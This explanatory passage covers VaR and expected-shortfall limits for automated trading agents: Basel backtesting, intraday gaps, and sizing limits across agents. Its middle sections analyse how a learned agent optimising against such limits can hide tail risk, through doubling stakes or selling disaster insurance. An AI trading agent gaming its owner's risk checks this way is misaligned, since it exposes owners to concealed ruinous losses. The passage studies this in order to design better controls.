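A one-day limit also allows more bad days than it may appear to. If the 99 per cent VaR is correct and the days are independent, the chance of at least one loss above it is 18 per cent over 20 trading days and 92 per cent over 250.

### Backtesting and the Basel zones

Backtesting compares past VaR estimates with the losses that followed. A day on which the loss exceeds VaR is an exception. At a 99 per cent confidence level, 250 trading days should produce about 2.5 exceptions.

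The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts a bank's model into one of three zones by its number of exceptions in 250 days. More exceptions mean a higher multiplier on the bank's capital requirement. The last two columns of the table show how often a model would fall into each zone, calculated from probabilities in the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

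| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Correct model | Model with exceptions on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

If a model's exceptions occur twice as often as they should, it has a 43.9 per cent chance of a green result. If they occur three times as often, the chance is still about one in eight. The Basel Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off would reliably accept correct models and reject bad ones.

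The multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.70 after five exceptions in 250 days because that many exceptions suggest that VaR covers only 98 per cent of days. If returns are normally distributed, a bank would have to raise VaR by about 13 per cent to cover 99 per cent, which matches the increase in the multiplier. The Committee notes that returns with more extreme days may need a larger correction.

Banks must also test each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at 99 per cent, or more than 30 at 97.5 per cent, can no longer use its own model to set capital. A day with no VaR estimate or no profit figure counts as an exception. Counting missing days this way would also suit an agent's owner, because otherwise a program that crashed on the worst days could have a good record.

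### Why capital rules moved to expected shortfall

VaR doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. Suppose an event contract costs 99 cents and pays 1 dollar with a probability of 99.2 per cent. An agent buys 5,000 contracts for 4,950 dollars. It gains 50 dollars if the event happens and loses 4,950 if it doesn't. Since the chance of a loss is only 0.8 per cent, the 99 per cent VaR is minus 50 dollars, in other words a gain. ES is

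0.8 × 4,950 − 0.2 × 50 = 3,950 dollars,

because the large loss accounts for 0.8 of the worst 1 per cent of cases. An agent that made an independent bet like this each day would average two exceptions in 250 days, well within the green zone, and those two losses would use up almost the whole account.

In its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), the Basel Committee criticised VaR for not measuring the size of losses in the tail and for giving banks an incentive to take on tail risk. A learned agent could respond to the same incentive. The Committee decided to base capital on ES at 97.5 per cent, which it considered broadly as strict as VaR at 99 per cent. In the running case with normal returns, ES is 468 dollars and VaR is 465 dollars at these levels. The Committee also expected ES at 97.5 per cent to be generally more stable and often less sensitive to extreme observations.

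Backtests still use VaR. Carver, in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, reported that regulators considered this sufficient, although it leaves the tail untested. VaR is easier to check because each day's loss either exceeds it or doesn't, whereas ES is an average of rare losses. At 97.5 per cent, 250 days contain only about six such losses, and one crash can dominate the average. The Basel Committee accepted a similar compromise for default risk, proposing VaR at 99.9 per cent because ES at that level might be "too unstable".

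### Carrying the measure over to an agent

An owner might reason that a measure used for bank trading desks should work for an agent that trades the same shares. That argument needs four premises:

1. The holdings stay fixed over the period.
2. Past returns describe the next period.
3. The period matches the episode.
4. Enough history exists to estimate the worst 1 per cent.

If all four are true, a one-day VaR limit controls how often the agent's day ends with a loss above the limit.

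Human trading desks don't fully satisfy these premises either. Xia and colleagues note that VaR and ES assume stable return distributions and known correlations between assets. To allow for changing markets, the Basel Committee requires banks to base ES on the most severe 12 months for their portfolio in a history going back at least to 2007. An agent's owner can also use a stress period, but only for assets that existed then.

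Matching the period to the episode takes some care. Daily returns usually run from one close to the next, so they include overnight price jumps. An agent that sells everything before the close avoids those jumps, so a VaR based on daily returns may overstate its risk. An agent with a task to finish may have episodes that vary in length, from ten minutes one time to three days the next. No single holding period fits, so its owner would have to measure losses per task.

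Price history may also be missing. A newly issued crypto token has no record of bad days, and each event contract settles only once. In 2013 the Basel Committee proposed that a bank could include a risk in its ES model only if it had at least 24 real prices a year, no more than a month apart. When there is too little data, the Committee has banks use a stress scenario, or the maximum possible loss if they cannot produce an acceptable scenario. Under the maximum-loss rule, an agent with 1,000 dollars of a new token would count the full 1,000 dollars as its possible loss.

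### An agent that holds nothing overnight

Suppose the agent trades every half hour, keeps 10,000 dollars in shares for most of the day and sells everything before the close. A program that follows bank practice calculates VaR from the agent's end-of-day holdings. There are none, so VaR is zero every evening and the 250 dollar limit never blocks an order. But if the shares have a volatility of 2 per cent over the trading session, the agent may lose more than 465 dollars on one day in a hundred.

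The Basel Committee recognises this weakness. Its guidance says that bank models measure a static portfolio and are not meant to capture losses from trading during the day. Banks must therefore backtest against two results. The hypothetical result revalues yesterday's closing positions at today's prices, while the actual result includes trades made during the day. Banks must use whichever result produces more exceptions.

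For this agent, the hypothetical result is always zero and produces no exceptions, while the actual result produces one on every losing day. If half of all days lose money, that makes about 125 exceptions in 250 days, far into the red zone. The backtest would reveal the problem within a few weeks, but an end-of-day VaR limit would still not restrict the agent's trading.

The two bank results also leave out fees and commissions. An owner backtesting an agent that trades 13 times a day should include them.

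A better check recalculates VaR from current holdings before every order. At noon, eight half-hours remain, so VaR for the rest of the day is 465 × √(8/13), or about 365 dollars. The check would now refuse the full position. But it still ignores losses already taken, so an agent that has lost 250 dollars by noon could pass with a position whose VaR is another 250 dollars. The owner can subtract the day's loss from the allowance or rely on a halt.

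Even with frequent updates, each calculation assumes that the agent will stop trading. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall by 2 per cent of its opening price in the morning, and again in the afternoon. Three agents each start the day with 5,000 dollars' worth of the share.

| Agent's rule at noon | Four equally likely results, in dollars | Average loss in the worst quarter of days |
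|---|---|---|
| Keep the holding | +200, 0, 0, −200 | 200 dollars |
| Sell if the morning lost money | +200, 0, −100, −100 | 100 dollars |
| Double the holding if the morning lost money | +200, +100, 0, −300 | 300 dollars |

All three agents have the same holdings in the morning and make zero profit on average. A calculation from those holdings gives each a loss of 200 dollars in the worst quarter of days, which is right only for the agent that keeps its shares.

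### Measuring the policy instead of the portfolio

An owner can avoid assuming that holdings stay fixed by measuring the losses from the agent's whole policy. A program runs the agent from opening to close on many past or simulated days, including all its trades and costs, and records each day's total profit or loss. The owner calculates VaR and ES from these daily totals. For the agent that sells everything before the close, this method gives a realistic number instead of the zero produced by the end-of-day calculation.

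Researchers in reinforcement learning already use this approach. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) defines its training objective as the ES of a policy's total loss at the end of the episode. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) trained agents to trade an asset whose price tends to return to an average. It then simulated 10,000 episodes with each agent and compared the agents' average results over their worst 20 per cent of episodes.

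Adding up the risk of each step gives a different answer from measuring the risk of the whole day. With a constant 10,000 dollar holding and independent normal returns, ES for one half-hour is 533 / √13, or about 148 dollars. The 13 half-hours add up to 1,922 dollars, but ES for the whole day is 533, because 13 very bad half-hours are unlikely to happen on the same day. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection* uses a sum of step-by-step charges and distinguishes it from the ES of the final loss. In the mean-reverting market, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* found that agents trained on a step-by-step risk measure were more cautious and earned less on average at higher risk levels.

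A policy's VaR is hard to use as a pre-trade check because it describes the agent's trading as a whole, so one order barely changes it. It is more useful for deciding whether to let the agent trade at all. Once the agent is running, a check on its current holdings can still stop an unusually large position.

### The cost in data

Estimating losses on the worst 1 per cent of days requires many days of data. If the true one-day VaR is 465 dollars and returns are normal, an estimate taken directly from 250 independent daily results has a typical error of about 47 dollars. For ES, the error is about 58 dollars. With 10,000 results, the errors fall to about 7 and 9 dollars, but 10,000 trading days is almost 40 years.

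A simulator can easily produce 10,000 days, and running a small policy through them costs little, but a language model costs more. At the hypothetical price of 5 cents per cycle used earlier, 13 cycles a day cost 65 cents, so 10,000 days would cost 6,500 dollars, nearly two-thirds of the account. A new model or a changed instruction creates a different policy, so the owner would have to pay for the test again.

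Backtests can also understate the tail losses a language model agent would have in a new crash, because its training text may describe past ones. An agent trained on accounts of the March 2020 crash, for example, may sell just before it in a backtest. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies, warns that these agents create additional ways for historical outcomes to influence decisions. Using only days after the model's training data ends avoids the problem but may leave just a few months of results.

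### Tests on learned agents

The most detailed recent test is in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The agent manages the risk from options that clients buy and sell. The standard method, delta hedging, holds enough of the underlying index to cancel the options' delta, their sensitivity to small moves in the index. Each day the agent sees the index price and the delta, and chooses a hedge between −0.2 and 2 times the standard one. The researchers trained it to limit the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, using S&P 500 data from 1996 to 2017, and tested five separately trained versions on data from January 2018 to August 2023.

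Each episode lasts 40 trading days and the agent rebalances daily, so the study measures the ES of a policy. The table shows ES at 95 per cent in the study's profit units.

| Market during the episode | ES, delta hedging | ES, agent | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling and volatile | 201.9 | 184.0 | −8.9% |
| Falling and calmer | 67.6 | 64.6 | −4.4% |
| Rising and calmer | 50.9 | 54.7 | +7.4% |
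| Rising and volatile | 122.5 | 134.6 | +9.9% |
| All episodes | 80.2 | 77.7 | −3.1% |

The agent had learned to keep a small bet on falling prices, especially after the index had already dropped. This works like insurance and costs 0.65 units of average profit per episode. The best of six simple hedging rules, tuned on the training data, achieved about half the overall reduction in tail loss.

The overall gain of 2.5 units is uncertain because the episodes overlap. They start on 1,386 different dates, but the period has room for only about 35 separate 40-day episodes, and the worst 5 per cent of 35 is fewer than two. When Chen and colleagues treated the start dates as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain ran from 1.1 to 3.8 units. When they resampled blocks of 63 trading days to allow for the overlap, it ran from −2.1 to 8.1, which includes zero. The second interval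 seems fairer, so almost six years of daily data were not enough to establish that the agent reduced ES.

The researchers also trained agents on simulated prices and tested them on the same real data. An agent trained with constant volatility had a tail loss 1.0 per cent larger than delta hedging. Training with randomly changing volatility made the loss 1.1 per cent smaller than delta hedging, compared with 3.3 per cent smaller for the three versions trained on historical data in this comparison. A simulator can supply any number of episodes, but they don't help much if it leaves out the kind of market that causes the worst losses.

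Agents trained to improve VaR gained less on the measure they were trained for. The 95 per cent VaR agent improved that measure by 1.0 per cent. The 99 per cent VaR agent improved its measure by 0.4 per cent, and at least one of its three runs did worse than delta hedging. The researchers did not train a separate agent for 99 per cent ES because their network represented possible outcomes with 99 points, so the worst 1 per cent contained only one point and the result would have been the same as for VaR.

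This study used ES as a training goal and did not block trades that exceeded a maximum ES. Few published tests of learned trading agents appear to enforce such a limit. FinPos, described earlier, uses ES only to cap single trades. Xia and colleagues list VaR and ES limits among the standard pre-trade checks, but find that papers on trading agents rarely describe their safety mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce. They recommend that researchers report at least the confidence level, the holding period and the span of data behind any VaR limit.

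Other studies of risk controls report drawdown instead. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) tested an agent on the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether from May 2021 to May 2026. Its largest drawdown was 36.6 per cent with risk controls and 51.0 per cent without. In the two most recent sub-periods, however, the version without controls had a smaller drawdown and a higher return. *FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026) reports that its constraints reduced the largest drawdown from 58.37 to 56.09 per cent, which is still a large loss for an owner. Drawdown records the worst fall in one price history, so it can't show how often to expect a loss of a given size.

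*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) comes closer to backtesting a limit, although it tests stop-losses rather than VaR. It compares every losing trade with the stop that applied when the position opened. Stops covered 97.5 per cent of the total loss, and 1.5 per cent of losing trades lost more than one and a half times the declared amount. An owner could test VaR the same way by saving each day's estimate before trading starts and comparing it with that day's loss.

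## When the agent optimises against the risk limit

VaR and ES measure the losses of an existing portfolio or policy. Training keeps changing a learned agent's policy to earn more reward, and can produce one whose losses fall where the estimate doesn't count them. A limit that restrains a trader who never plans around it may therefore fail to restrain an agent that searches for the best policy the limit allows.

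### Doubling the stake after each loss

Suppose an agent can bet at even odds. It stakes 1 unit, stops if it wins, and doubles its stake if it loses, for up to seven rounds. A win in any round recovers the earlier losses and leaves a gain of 1 unit. The agent loses money only if all seven bets fail, which has a probability of 1/128. It then loses 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 units.

The 99 per cent VaR shows no loss, because the chance of losing is only 0.78 per cent. The 99 per cent ES does show one:

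0.78125 × 127 − 0.21875 × 1 = 99 units.

| Rounds allowed | Chance of losing every bet | Loss if that happens | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 127 | −1 (a gain) | 99 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,023 | −1 (a gain) | 99 |

A VaR limit of 10 units would allow three rounds, forbid four to six, and allow seven or more. An agent maximising its chance of ending the day ahead would respond to this limit by raising its largest possible loss.

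ES is harder to get around, but it stops rising after the seventh round. Each further round halves the chance of the loss and roughly doubles its size, so ES stays at 99 units. If a unit is 2.50 dollars, every plan of seven or more rounds has an ES of 247.50 dollars and passes an ES limit of 250 dollars, even though the possible loss grows from 317.50 dollars with seven rounds to 5,117.50 dollars with eleven.

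A cap of 8 units per bet stops the agent after four rounds. It then has a 1/16 chance of losing 15 units, which VaR shows. The cap doesn't require estimating any probabilities. But it doesn't stop the agent from starting another sequence, so the owner also needs a limit on the day's total loss that halts the agent.

### A cautious investor under a VaR limit

A VaR limit can also increase the worst losses of an investor who dislikes risk. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) study an investor who trades continuously in shares and a safe bond to get the best result at the end of a period. The limit requires the investor's wealth to finish above a floor with a probability of, say, 99 per cent.

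In good markets, the investor does about as well as without the limit. In moderately bad ones, the investor finishes exactly at the floor. In the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, the investor has no protection, because protection against a crash costs the most and the limit doesn't require it. Protecting against moderately bad outcomes also costs money, which leaves the investor poorer in all the others. Large losses are therefore larger than they would be without the limit.

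One of the paper's numerical cases has a floor of 90 per cent of starting wealth after one year. For a 10,000 dollar account, its formulas give a final balance of about 4,490 dollars or less in the worst 1 per cent of outcomes without the limit, and about 4,000 dollars or less with it. With the limit, the account never finishes between 4,000 and 9,000 dollars. The losses are this large because the investor borrows heavily, holding shares worth 1.6 times the account in the paper's single-stock example.

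The limit also changes how the investor trades during the year. When the account could still finish above or below the floor, the investor may hold more shares than they would without the limit, hoping to get back above the floor. This is a milder form of doubling a bet after a loss. Basak and Shapiro find that if many investors follow such limits, share prices become more volatile in falling markets.

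Their remedy is to limit the expected size of the shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices, rather than its probability. Under this limit, the investor never holds more shares than they would without it and has more money left in the worst outcomes. Sudden price jumps may also reduce the problem. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that jump risk also pushes an investor with a VaR limit to protect against the worst outcomes, but that an investor who underestimates the jumps will break the limit.

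### A trader whose losses stop counting

Basak and Shapiro's investor cares about every dollar lost. A trader at a bank may not, since a trader who loses a billion dollars of the bank's money loses a job and a reputation, much like one who loses a hundred million. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove that neither VaR nor ES restrains such a trader if four premises are true:

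1. The trader's dissatisfaction grows much more slowly than the loss. Limited liability, where losses beyond some amount cost the trader nothing, is enough.
2. The trader can buy or sell any payoff that depends on the final share price, in any quantity, at a fixed price.
3. For some outcomes, the price of a promise to pay 1 dollar is an arbitrarily large multiple of the outcome's probability.
4. The limit applies once, to the result at the end of the period.

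The trader can then achieve the same maximum utility, or personal score for the result, with the limit as without it, however tight the limit is.

The proof uses a payoff with only two values, a steady gain and a rare disaster. Suppose the 99 per cent ES limit is 250 dollars and the trader wants to gain 1,000 dollars whenever no disaster occurs. The trader can keep ES exactly at the limit by making the disaster rarer as it becomes larger. In the fourth column, the trader's own losses are assumed to stop at 10,000 dollars.

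| Chance of disaster | Loss in the disaster | 99% ES | Average cost of disasters to the trader | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,500 dollars | 250 dollars | 10 dollars | 132,250 |
| 0.01% | 124,000 dollars | 250 dollars | 1 dollar | 1,537,600 |
| 0.001% | 1,249,000 dollars | 250 dollars | 0.10 dollars | 15,600,010 |

In the first row, for example, the disaster makes up one tenth of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes and a 1,000 dollar gain makes up the rest, so ES is 0.1 × 11,500 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 250 dollars. The trader's own cost falls towards zero while whoever has to cover the losses faces an increasingly large disaster. A VaR limit doesn't prevent this either, because VaR can never exceed ES at the same confidence level.

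The trader funds the 1,000 dollar gain by selling insurance against the disaster. The average payout on this insurance is at most 12.50 dollars, so buyers would have to pay about 80 times that amount, which is why the third premise matters. For larger gains, the multiple approaches 100, which is 1 divided by the 1 per cent that ES measures.

Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, turn this into an exact test. They define a ρ-arbitrage, where ρ (rho) is the risk measure, as a portfolio that costs nothing or less, has a measured risk of zero or less, and has some chance of a gain. ES grows in proportion to the size of a portfolio, so the ES of a ρ-arbitrage stays at or below zero at any size, and a trader can hold any amount of it without breaking the limit. The paper proves that the limit fails against an otherwise risk-neutral trader with limited liability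 if and only if a ρ-arbitrage exists.

How often one exists depends on the market. If returns are normally distributed and the trader can hold only the assets themselves, whether one exists depends on the Sharpe ratio, which is an asset's average return above the interest rate divided by its volatility. ES at 99 per cent is then 2.665 times volatility minus the average return, so it is zero or negative only if the Sharpe ratio is at least 2.665. Armstrong and Brigo consider a ratio that high unrealistic for investments of a year or less.

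If the trader can also buy and sell every payoff on a share, the standard Black–Scholes model of option prices always contains outcomes priced at more than 100 times their probability, unless the share's Sharpe ratio is zero. The theorem is correct for the model, but these outcomes may be too rare to base a business on. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 over one year, for example, the share's return would have to be more than 11 standard deviations below its average.

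The results are more worrying with real option prices. Armstrong and Brigo took buying and selling prices from five days in February 2014 for S&P 500 options expiring in March, and searched for portfolios that would defeat an ES limit. They used two probability models, one in which volatility changes over time and one fitted to the option prices. At 99 per cent confidence, they found such portfolios on all five days under both models. They assumed that the trader could buy or sell any quantity at the quoted prices. The level at which ES began to fail also varied between two runs of the same simulation, so the exact thresholds are unreliable.

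A limit on the average squared loss, shown in the last column of the disaster table, would eventually block the trade, because this average grows about tenfold with each row. Armstrong and Brigo prove more generally that a limit works if it penalises large losses more than in proportion to their size, as long as the market has finitely many assets and no genuine arbitrage (a free chance of profit with no possible loss). But someone still has to estimate the probability of the disaster, and 500 days of price history will probably contain no example of an event that happens once in 100,000 days.

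### Applying the limit throughout trading

The fourth premise is the easiest to remove, since an owner can check the limit all day. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, study a trader who is just as indifferent to extreme losses but faces the limit at every moment. Each check assumes that the current holding stays fixed over a short window, such as one day. With no interest and normal returns, the VaR of a holding is

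holding × (2.326 × volatility − average return),

where both volatility and average return refer to the window. If the amount in brackets is positive, VaR rises with the holding, so any VaR limit also caps the holding. If it is zero or negative, the trader can buy an unlimited amount without breaking the limit.

The limit therefore binds only if the Sharpe ratio over the window is below 2.326, or 2.665 for ES. This condition does not depend on the size of the limit, so a limit of 1 dollar fails to bind in the same cases as a limit of 1,000 dollars.

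For a share with a daily volatility of 2 per cent, the one-day VaR limit would fail only if its average return were at least 4.65 per cent a day. At a more plausible 0.04 per cent, the 250 dollar limit in the running case caps the holding at about 5,420 dollars, compared with 5,370 at zero. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a VaR or ES limit that works in this way has the same effect as a cap on notional.

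A longer window or a lower confidence level makes failure more likely. For a one-year window, the threshold is an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.33 at 99 per cent confidence but only 1.28 at 90 per cent, which a lucky backtest could easily show. An owner can avoid the problem by assuming an average return of zero in the VaR calculation, and in any case should not use the agent's own forecast.

The implied cap prevents the disaster trade because a trader who builds that payoff from shares may need a very large holding near the end of the period. A VaR check before each bet works the same way in the doubling game. A 64-unit bet at even odds has a VaR of 64 units, so a limit of 8 units stops the agent after four rounds.

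The cap still leaves the trader with poor incentives. When the share's average return equals the interest rate, the best policy for this trader is to hold the maximum until the account rises above a certain level, which falls to zero by the end of the period, and then sell everything. A limit that satisfies the theorem can also be much too loose for the owner. In another numerical case, with an ES limit over 30 trading days, a risk-averse manager would have done better to forbid trading if the limit exceeded about 130 per cent of the starting capital.

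A trader with access to options and other derivatives can again get around the ES limit, even when it is checked continuously. The trader sells insurance against a very unlikely event, which barely affects ES. If the market moves towards that event and ES approaches the limit, the trader closes the position and sells a larger amount of insurance against an even less likely event.

Something roughly similar can happen in the doubling game. Suppose the agent has lost all seven bets and is down 127 units. It then proposes another seven-round plan, starting with a stake of 128. This plan has a 127/128 chance of gaining 128 units and otherwise loses 16,256, so its VaR again shows no loss. A check that judges each plan without counting earlier losses would approve it.

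### Whether learned agents fit the premises

These results describe the best policy for a trader who has a given utility function and knows all the probabilities. None of the papers involved training an agent. A program has no job or reputation to lose, so whether the results apply to a learned agent depends first on its reward. The agent has limited liability if losses beyond some point no longer reduce its reward.

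In *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025) examine whether an investor under a risk limit always has a best portfolio, or whether in some markets a larger position is always better. If the reward stays finite when the account reaches zero, their test uses the ratio of the penalty for a loss to the reward for an equal gain as the loss and gain become very large. The reward can rule out unlimited positions by itself only if this ratio grows without bound. Otherwise the risk limit must rule them out, and neither VaR nor ES does so in every market.

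The table applies the test to three possible rewards and also gives the average score of the seven-round doubling plan. The account starts with 128 units.

| Reward | Score without betting | Average score of doubling | Best position in every market under a VaR or ES limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, with all losses counted | 0 | 0 | No |
| Profit, with losses above 10 units counted as 10 | 0 | 0.91 | No |
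| Logarithm of the account's value | 4.852 | 4.822 | Yes |

Capping the losses that count towards an agent's reward can make a fair bet attractive. A developer might do this without thinking about risk, for example by clipping rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable. A simulator that resets an overdrawn account to zero has the same effect on an agent that trades with borrowed money.

Ordinary profit also fails the test, even though it counts every loss in full. Baggiani and colleagues give the example of a bond that might default. Suppose an agent can borrow to buy a bond that gains 6 dollars per 100 after interest, but loses the whole 100 with a probability of 1 in 2,000. The 99 per cent ES per 100 dollars is 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 6 = −0.70 dollars, so no ES limit restricts the holding. The average profit is almost 6 dollars, so an agent rewarded for profit would borrow as much as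 it could. A bond with such good terms is unlikely to exist, and Baggiani and colleagues stress that ES can still work in a particular market.

A logarithmic reward falls to minus infinity as the account approaches zero, which makes total ruin unacceptable at any odds. Software can't use an infinite score, so a developer may set a minimum account value for the calculation, such as 1 dollar. Losing all of a 10,000 dollar account then lowers the reward by 9.21 points, while a 1 per cent gain raises it by about 0.01. The agent would accept a chance of ruin of about 1 in 900 for that gain. Debt beyond the account doesn't lower the reward any further. Even with an exact logarithm, a VaR limit can increase losses in the worst outcomes, as it did for the investor with logarithmic utility in Basak and Shapiro's numerical case.

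An agent can also behave as if it had limited liability because its training data contains no disaster. Suppose a developer trains an agent on 500 simulated days, and a ten-round doubling plan fails with a probability of 1/1,024 each day. The plan has a 61 per cent chance of never failing in training. In that case, it appears to gain 1 unit every day without risk, so even a logarithmic reward favours it.

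The theorem's market premises fit a retail agent less well, because an agent that pays for its holdings in full and cannot short can't lose more than the account. It can still take a risk that its owner would refuse. An agent that gains 10 dollars on a normal day could have a 0.026 per cent daily chance of losing the whole 10,000 dollars, with an ES of about 250 dollars. Its chance of ruin over 250 trading days would be about 6 per cent. A VaR limit would allow a daily chance of almost 1 per cent, or about 92 per cent over the same period. Futures and uncovered options fit the premises better, because their losses can exceed the deposit.

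The options market maker described earlier, which was trained to reduce its ES, learned to keep a small bet on falling prices, the opposite of selling disaster insurance. But it could only adjust a hedge within a fixed range, so it had little opportunity to hide losses in the tail. An owner could test whether an agent does this by adding a contract to the simulator that pays a little almost every day and occasionally loses a huge amount. If the agent buys more of the contract after the owner introduces a VaR limit, the limit has made the agent's behaviour worse.

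### Training under an ES limit

Developers can include ES in training instead of only checking it afterwards. Reinforcement learning papers usually call it CVaR. The problem is to maximise average profit while keeping the ES of the episode's total loss within a limit. With a learned price λ, as in Lagrangian training, and the formula for ES as a minimum, the score for one episode is

profit − λ × (v + max(loss − v, 0) / 0.01 − limit).

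The program adjusts v until it settles near the 99 per cent VaR. If v is 200 dollars, a loss of 150 dollars adds nothing to the middle term, while a loss of 300 dollars adds 100 / 0.01 = 10,000. Each dollar of loss above v is multiplied by 100 because such losses occur on only about one day in a hundred.

This makes the training signal very uneven. A batch of 100 independent episodes has a 37 per cent chance of containing no loss in the worst 1 per cent, and the next batch may contain two or three. The agent also needs its loss so far as an input, just as an agent with a spending budget needs its remaining budget. After losing 190 dollars, it is close to the point where further losses are heavily penalised, and current prices alone don't show this.

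Training under an ES limit doesn't remove the weakness in the doubling example, since the seven-round and ten-round plans have the same ES.

### A plan that passes in the morning and fails at noon

Suppose an owner sets a one-day ES limit of 250 dollars at 99 per cent. On one day in a hundred, the agent receives an offer at noon to take a bet that gains 600 dollars or loses 500 with equal chance. On all other days it holds cash. It plans to accept the bet whenever it appears.

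| Time of the check | Chance of losing 500 dollars | 99% ES | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, before the agent knows whether the offer will come | 0.5% | 250 dollars | Accepted |
| Noon, after the offer has come | 50% | 500 dollars | Rejected |

Nothing went wrong between the two checks. In the morning, days on which the possible loss occurred made up only half of the worst 1 per cent, but once the offer had arrived, the other days no longer mattered.

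*Beyond CVaR* (2025) calls a policy time-consistent if the rest of it is still the best choice at every later point. The plan above isn't time-consistent, because an agent that applied the same limit again at noon would abandon it. The doubling plan has the same problem. It passes an ES limit of 100 units at the start, but after one lost bet the chance of losing all 127 units is 1/64 and ES rises to 127 units.

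An agent can commit to its morning plan, which earns an average of 50 dollars each time the offer appears. A policy trained by reinforcement learning keeps to its plan automatically if nobody changes it after training. A language model decides again in every cycle, so if its instructions include the limit, it may well refuse the bet at noon. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a limit on the final result doesn't determine what a trader will do until someone specifies whether the trader can commit in advance.

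A developer can avoid the conflict by applying ES one step at a time, starting from the end. At noon, ES is 500 dollars if the offer has come and zero if it hasn't. The morning calculation takes the worst 1 per cent of these two numbers, which is also 500, so the agent rejects the plan from the start. This gives consistent answers, but the morning figure is twice the true ES, and the agent misses a profitable bet. *Beyond CVaR* adds that consistent preferences of this kind guarantee a time-consistent policy only when there is a single best policy. If several are equally good, further conditions are needed.

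Some researchers have tried to keep the original ES by adjusting the percentage of results it averages as the day goes on. In the example, the worst 1 per cent of days includes half of the possible results of the noon bet, so the calculation at noon averages the worst 50 per cent of results. This gives a loss of 500 dollars, which has a weight of one half in the morning's total of 250 dollars. An algorithm can store the current percentage as part of the state and work backwards from the end of the day.

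The method correctly measures the ES of a fixed policy, but it can fail when the algorithm is also choosing the policy. The right percentage at noon depends on which results end up being the worst, and the agent's later actions affect that. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that a widely used version can miss the best policy however finely it divides the percentages. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that the algorithm's estimate of ES can also be better than the true ES of the policy it produces. An owner who relied on that estimate could approve an agent that breaks its limit. It is safer to measure the finished policy's ES over simulated days, as described earlier.

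## Choosing the size of a limit

The running case has so far used a halt at 300 dollars a day and a cap of 5,000 dollars per share, with no explanation of either number. An owner can start with the total loss they would accept before ending the experiment, say 3,000 of the 10,000 dollars, and use it to set limits for each day and each order.

### From a total loss to a day and an order

A daily limit resets, so the losses it permits add up. If an agent may lose 5 per cent of the current balance each day and does so on ten days, 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of the original balance is left. If the limit is instead fixed at 500 dollars a day and the account starts with 10,000 dollars, ten such losses leave 50 per cent, because the limit doesn't shrink with the account.

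Suppose the owner reviews the account every 20 trading days and wants at least 7,000 dollars left even if the agent loses the maximum every day. The daily share d then has to satisfy

(1 − d)²⁰ ≥ 0.7,

which gives 1.77 per cent, or 177 dollars on the first day. The running case's 300 dollars would use up the whole 3,000 in ten days.

Twenty maximum losses in a row are unlikely unless the agent is broken, so this is a strict way to set a daily limit. The owner can instead add a second halt, based on the account's total loss, that never resets. The daily limit then mainly gives the owner time to notice a problem before the total halt triggers. A limit of 300 dollars a day gives at least ten trading days, while 1,000 dollars a day gives only three. Since prices can jump past any halt, the owner should set the total halt at an account value somewhat above 7,000 dollars.

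The largest holding follows from the daily limit and an assumption about price jumps:

largest holding = daily loss limit / largest assumed jump.

If a share might fall 30 per cent before the agent can sell, a 300 dollar loss limit allows a holding of 1,000 dollars. The 5,000 dollar cap is consistent with the 300 dollar halt only if no share ever falls more than 6 per cent before the agent can sell. An owner who keeps both numbers should expect to lose 1,500 dollars occasionally, which is half of the total they were willing to lose. Event contracts can fall straight to zero, so the largest holding for them is 300 dollars.

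A cap on each order can be lower still. An agent that trades every half hour and may buy at most $250 of shares at a time needs four orders to reach $1,000, which gives somebody an hour and a half to notice that it is buying the wrong share.

### Adding limits across agents

Suppose an owner runs twenty agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing 500 dollars on any given day. The total risk depends on whether the agents fail separately or together.

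| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day | 100 dollars | 100 dollars |
| Chance of at least one 500 dollar loss | 18% | 1% |
| Chance of losing 1,000 dollars or more | 1.7% | 1% |
| Chance of losing 10,000 dollars | Practically zero | 1% |

Agents that run on the same language model, with similar instructions and the same news, are probably closer to the right-hand column. Even a small shared risk matters. If a tenth of each agent's risk comes from a fault that hits all twenty at once, the chance of losing 10,000 dollars is 0.1 per cent on any one day but 22 per cent over 250 trading days.

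An owner who wants to lose no more than 3,000 dollars in a day can therefore give each agent 150 dollars and stay within that amount in both cases. With 500 dollars each, the total exceeds 3,000 only if seven or more agents fail on the same day. If the agents fail independently, the chance of that is below one in a billion, but few owners could show that their agents are independent.

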